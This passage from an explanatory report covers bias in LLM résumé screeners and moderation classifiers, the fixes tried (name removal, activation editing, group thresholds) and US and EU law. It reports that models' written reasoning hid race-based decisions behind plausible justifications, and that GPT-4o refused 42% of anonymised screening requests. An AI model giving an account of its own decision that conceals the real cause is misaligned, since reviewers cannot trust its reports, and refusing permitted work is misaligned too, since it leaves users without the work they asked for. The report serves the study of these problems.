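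Part of the increase may come from the change in approval rates. In the simple version, the open models approved 86% to 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. Mistral's approval rate fell from 87% to 40% in the realistic version, where more decisions were close. But if its preference had stayed the same on the log-odds scale, this change would have raised the gap from 2 points to only about 4, and the actual gap was 11. The experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without any instruction, so the instructions may have helped somewhat.

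Karvonen and Marks then removed the direct signs of identity and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Across this test and the one with a highly selective General Motors job, the gaps reached 7.6 points. Removing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap, which supports race, rather than the colleges' prestige, as the explanation.

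The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, changed its decision when the name changed, and again found none. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman, calling her government experience transferable, but rejected a white man with the same résumé, partly because of that experience. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object to it.

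Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether telling models to disregard name and gender reduces bias. They used 60 résumés in Japanese format and some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Women's names raised scores by 0.16 points on a 10-point scale, and the instruction reduced this gap by 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could plausibly be as large as 0.068 points, about two-fifths of the gap, so the instruction might have some effect but very probably doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tried only one wording.

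Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. The test therefore can't show how well anonymising works for real women and men, whose résumés also differ in other ways. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, even though the software had removed every name correctly.

### Editing a language model's activations

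For open models, Karvonen and Marks changed the *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They collected activations from an artificial set of short decision scenarios in which the person's race or gender varied. For each attribute and layer, they then followed these steps:

1. Average the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
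3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model processes a new application, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

If women average 4 along the gender direction and men average 2, every activation moves to 3. INLP would move them all to 0, a value the model may not normally encounter. When the researchers set the component to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction from activations is a special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

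The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked in the college test, although the directions came from names and explicit descriptions in unrelated scenarios. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of applicants approved in the realistic version.

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Applicants approved, before → after |
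|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit raised Gemma-3 12B's average approval rate by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in approval rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise this large. If two equally large groups have approval rates 12 points apart, moving both to any rate in between changes the average by at most 6 points. Even if race and gender each caused a 12-point gap, the limit would be 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset the standard for granting an interview.

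The method doesn't require knowing any applicant's race or gender, but it requires access to the model's activations. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through an outside service doesn't have that access. Karvonen and Marks could not test the method on those models either, though the companies that run them could.

### Separate thresholds

A developer who can see only a model's scores can still change the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to choose a cutoff for each group to achieve equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) or equalized odds. Equalized odds sometimes also requires random decisions near the cutoff.

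In the invented example of 100 men and 100 women, the screener recommended 40 of the 50 qualified men and 24 of the 40 qualified women, giving rates of 0.8 and 0.6. Lowering the women's threshold until 32 qualified women pass would close the gap. So would raising the men's threshold until only 30 qualified men pass.

The scores matter because they show which applicants came closest to passing. With only "yes" and "no" answers, the developer would have to overturn some rejections at random. Of the 70 rejected women, 16 are qualified. Accepting half of the 70 at random would let in the 8 qualified women needed, but also 27 unqualified ones. With useful scores, the developer could accept 8 qualified women and fewer unqualified ones.

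Adjusting a model's decision thresholds is hard to beat when the necessary information is available. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of evaluations and found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they could test. They used data in tables, not text, so the result may not hold for résumés or posts.

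*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard method assumes the developer knows everyone's true group. That information is often missing. Most pymetrics applicants had no race on record, and platforms rarely know a poster's group. Employers also have to consider whether the law allows a different cutoff for each group.

Threshold corrections can also become outdated when an employer changes models. Suppose an employer raised approvals for Black applicants by 2.12 points to cancel the race gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo. If it kept that adjustment after switching to GPT-4o-mini, which already favoured Black names by 0.61 points, it would create a gap of 2.73 points in favour of Black applicants.

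### Levelling down

Raising the men's threshold in the example above would make the true positive rates equal, but it would not help any woman. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*. Their main example is an imagined cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients for follow-up, which also produces more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, they can still close it by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

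Developers can unintentionally level down, meaning they narrow the gap between groups partly by worsening results for the better-served group. Software that looks for the most accurate model satisfying a fairness requirement will change the least certain decisions, since changing these reduces accuracy the least. Some of those decisions are in the better-served group, so its rate falls while the other group's rises. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group. Reporting only the difference between groups would hide this, because the difference is zero whether both rates are 0.8 or both are 0.3.

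One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group instead. Requiring that at least 80% of qualified applicants in each group pass would raise the rate for women in the example without changing the decisions about men. The employer would, however, have to interview more unqualified applicants.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help the other group, so their objection is weaker when places are limited. If an employer can interview exactly 80 people, adding women means removing men, so the men's loss makes the women's gain possible. The objection applies more clearly to moderation, which has no fixed number of places. For example, a platform that used Garg and colleagues' blind classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would have closed the gap between "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" by removing both sentences.

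### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what causes the gap. If a swap test shows that a prompted model reacts to names, the simplest remedy is to remove the names before the model sees the application, then check that the model still answers normally. Adding an instruction to the prompt is easy, but the employer shouldn't rely on it. If the model also reacts to clues such as colleges, or if its preference comes from post-training, someone with access to its activations can edit them.

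If a fine-tuned classifier has learned proxies from its training data, the developer can delete those that carry no information about the work and retrain it. Erasure can remove clues that no one would think to list, but it reduces accuracy more where gender and occupation are closely associated. For a toxicity classifier that has seen "gay" mostly in insults, adding harmless examples makes more sense than deleting the word, since a pretrained model may already associate it with insults. Logit pairing can narrow the remaining gap for the listed terms, but the developer should check how much abuse the classifier then misses.

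A gap may also remain because women and men describe different work, or because the classifier is less accurate for one group. Removing information about gender won't fix either problem, but better evidence about the job might. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal true positive rates gives employers a reason to collect that evidence. Until then, they can reduce the harm by lowering the threshold for the group whose qualified members the classifier misses more often, if the law permits it and they know who belongs to that group.

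None of these methods reliably corrects biased labels. If raters have misread harmless tweets in African American English, the platform has to collect new labels from people who understand the dialect.

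## What does the law require of screening and moderation systems?

An employer has to consider anti-discrimination law before changing one group's cutoff to correct a biased screener. In the US, the main such law for hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate federal statutes cover age and disability. None of these laws governs content moderation, which the European Union regulates in detail and the US mostly leaves to the platforms.

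### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of their group. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group disproportionately, even if nobody meant it to.

The counterfactual test corresponds to disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that to tell whether sex caused an employer's decision, one changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. Running the same résumé through a model under two names applies this method. Applicants rarely have such clear evidence about a human manager's decision.

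Disparate treatment also requires intent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, dismissed claims of intentional discrimination against a software vendor for lack of intent. The plaintiff argued that the vendor knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents the judge applied, knowing a policy's effects does not amount to intent. An applicant could therefore use a name-swap test to prove that a name changed a decision and still have no disparate treatment claim. An employer who knew that a model marked down Black names and kept using it would probably be in a weaker position than the vendor, since a model that reacts to names is hard to call a neutral policy.

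The impact ratio corresponds to a disparate impact claim, in which the plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact. The impact ratio does not account for qualifications, so they matter mainly at the defence stage. A screener that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else could fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful.

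The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and not from Title VII itself. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap, such as a selection-rate ratio of 0.85, can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove a violation, partly because the gap may be due to chance when few people applied.

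Many of the name effects in the audits would be hard to challenge under either theory. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names was far too consistent to be chance, but the impact ratio was about 0.98. A plaintiff would have trouble proving disparate treatment if the employer had not intended the preference, and the disparity might be too small for a disparate impact claim.

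### When the model favours women or Black applicants

Title VII protects men and white applicants too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names, women or both, so an applicant with a complaint might well be a white man. He would face the same difficulty over intent and the size of the gap.

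An employer can't safely defend such a preference as a way to increase diversity. On June 29, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The old defence covered deliberate, written plans, so it would seldom have applied to a preference that a model learned in training.

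Title VII also restricts the most direct way to correct bias. Since 1991, it has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, lowering the women's threshold until 32 qualified women passed would equalise the true positive rates, but that is the kind of adjustment the ban describes. The statute doesn't define "employment related tests", so an employer might argue that a résumé score isn't one, though it would be risky to rely on that argument.

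Discarding a screener's results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had passed. An employer that discards results because of race needs strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

The Court left employers more freedom to consider fairness while they design a test. Deleting proxies before training, or removing a model's internal signal for race as Karvonen and Marks did, therefore carries less legal risk than setting separate thresholds. Every applicant is still judged by the same program and the same cutoff. Employers would still have to document why they made the change.

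### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Bobby Scott cites a Bloomberg report that the agency would close the disparate-impact charges workers had filed.

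The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when it argued in an opinion that disparate-impact liability conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Employment Law Worldview, the department also favours a broader business-necessity defence and would require plaintiffs to propose a workable alternative to bring a claim. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting the workforce reports that employers file on race and sex. According to Seyfarth, the commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one, and employers must keep filing the reports unless the commission issues a final rule.

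The EEOC may also drop the four-fifths rule from its guidance. The agency plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. It had not issued a final rule as of July. The agency says in its summary of the plan that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

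Disparate impact remains part of the law despite these steps. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Applicants can still sue, but without the agency's investigators they have to obtain the evidence themselves, and few know which software screened them or how it treated other applicants.

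### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known US law that requires employers to measure bias in advance. Since July 5, 2023, employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The calculation depends on the tool's output. If it selects candidates, the auditor calculates the ordinary impact ratio from the selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scored above the median. Then

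impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue.

Using the median can hide a gap among the top candidates. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, where women averaged slightly higher, the impact ratio for men was 0.77 when 1% of men passed. If equal numbers of men and women applied, about 52% of the women and 48% of the men would score above the overall median, so the ratio in the audit would be 0.92.

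The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal the penalties for disabled and older applicants that researchers found in some post-trained models. It requires no name-swap test and no information about who was qualified, so it can't show whether groups' results differ because the model reacts to names or because the applicants differ in experience. The city's rules also let auditors combine data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found.

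Many tools may escape the audit. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer could therefore avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters only consult the software. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, however, people who were free to ignore severely biased recommendations followed them at least 85% of the time.

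*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called enforcement "ineffective" for July 2023 to June 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city agency responsible has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. A first violation can cost an employer $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each, with every day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. Thirty days of unlawful use of one tool could therefore cost at most $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, which is little to a large company.

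### State laws

Several states now apply their own discrimination laws to hiring software, regardless of what federal agencies do. California's regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They clarify that the state's existing discrimination law covers bias from AI, and they strongly encourage companies to audit their tools, according to Foley's *AI Hiring Targeted by Class Action and Proposed Legislation*.

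An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. But the words and career details that reveal gender in a résumé are too numerous to list in a statute.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on May 14, 2026. Mills attributes the "reasonable care" standard to the new act, but her article conflates the two acts, so it is weak evidence that the new act kept the standard.

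Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. Mills reports that the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A case against Workday is the main test of whether US law applies to the companies that make screening software. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's recruiting platform. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued on February 21, 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

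Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024, finding it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024). Mobley tried again, and on July 12, 2024, Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated rejecting candidates to its software.

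Lin asked at the hearing about a vendor whose hiring tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using it wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A general-purpose language model falls between these examples. Its developer may not have built it for hiring, but a recruiter can ask it to judge an applicant.

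That stage required only modest evidence. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants. His rejections would be much weaker proof of bias, because something in his résumé could explain all of them. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, 100 in a row would fail about one time in 2,700. Real odds vary greatly between jobs and applicants, so the figure shows only that his record was unusual, not why.

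Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which his lawyers say could have revealed his race to the software. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the software would have favoured him or counted it against him. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants linked to Morehouse.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on the age discrimination claims, which lets other applicants over 40 join the case. More than 15,000 have joined. On March 6, 2026, she ruled that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

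Workday has tested its products for bias, but the people suing it can't see the data. A judge ruled around June 1, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Such tests could be the best available evidence on whether the tools discriminate.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss a disability claim and claims under California law against Workday. She had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue as a class, although Gao and colleagues describe the ruling as requiring Workday to face class-action claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In the disability claim, one plaintiff, who has asthma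 and survived cancer, alleges that software can infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports its arguments. Workday contends that employers make the decisions, that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the success rates of all applicants would be more informative, since people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere.

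Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company calls the claims false. The plaintiffs in a separate case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, do not need to prove discrimination. They allege that Eightfold, another vendor, scored applicants without the disclosures that consumer-reporting law requires.

### The EU's AI Act

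European law puts more of the burden on developers before a system is used. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as "high-risk". Before putting one on the market, a company must examine its training and test data for likely biases, take steps to correct them, document how the system works and check that it complies with the Act. The company must also design the system so that people can oversee and override it. An employer who uses the system must monitor its performance, tell applicants and workers' representatives about it, and assign competent people to oversee it.

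Developers often lack the demographic data they need to measure bias, so the Act lets them process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they can't find or correct bias any other way. But it doesn't prescribe a measure of bias or set a threshold like the four-fifths rule. A developer might run a name-swap test, compare true positive rates or do neither, depending on how the technical standards are written and what regulators come to expect. Checking the training data can also miss bias, because a preference can come from the post-training of a language model that the recruitment company bought from someone else.

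The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems.

### Moderation in the EU and the US

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the author why, and whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute-settlement body. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints procedure.

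These rights help more with single mistakes than with patterns. A user whose harmless post about a gay wedding is removed will learn which rule the platform applied, but probably not that the word "gay" raised the classifier's score. If many such users appeal and win, someone who sorted the reversals by subject could find the pattern. Abuse that the system misses is discovered only when somebody reports it.

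The Act also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest ones must do so separately for each official EU language. That could reveal a classifier that works badly in Maltese, but not one that misreads African American English, because both dialects count as English. Suppose 5% of the English posts that a platform removes are in one dialect, and 20% of those removals are wrong, compared with 1.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is

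0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.015 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4%, which equals the rate implied by TikTok's figures for its automated decisions. The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their systems threaten fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. A comparison of error rates between dialects, or a swap test on identity terms, would fit naturally into such an assessment, but the Act leaves the choice of method to the platform.

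US law protects platforms' freedom to moderate. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from most lawsuits over posts they remove or leave up. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited what large platforms could remove and required them to explain removals to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority said that choosing which posts to include in a curated feed is expression, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices. The Court did not decide how far this protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour.

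Title VII doesn't apply to the moderation of users' posts because it covers only employment discrimination. No general federal law requires a US platform to test whether its classifier removes more harmless posts by Black or gay users than by others, or to publish the results of any such test.
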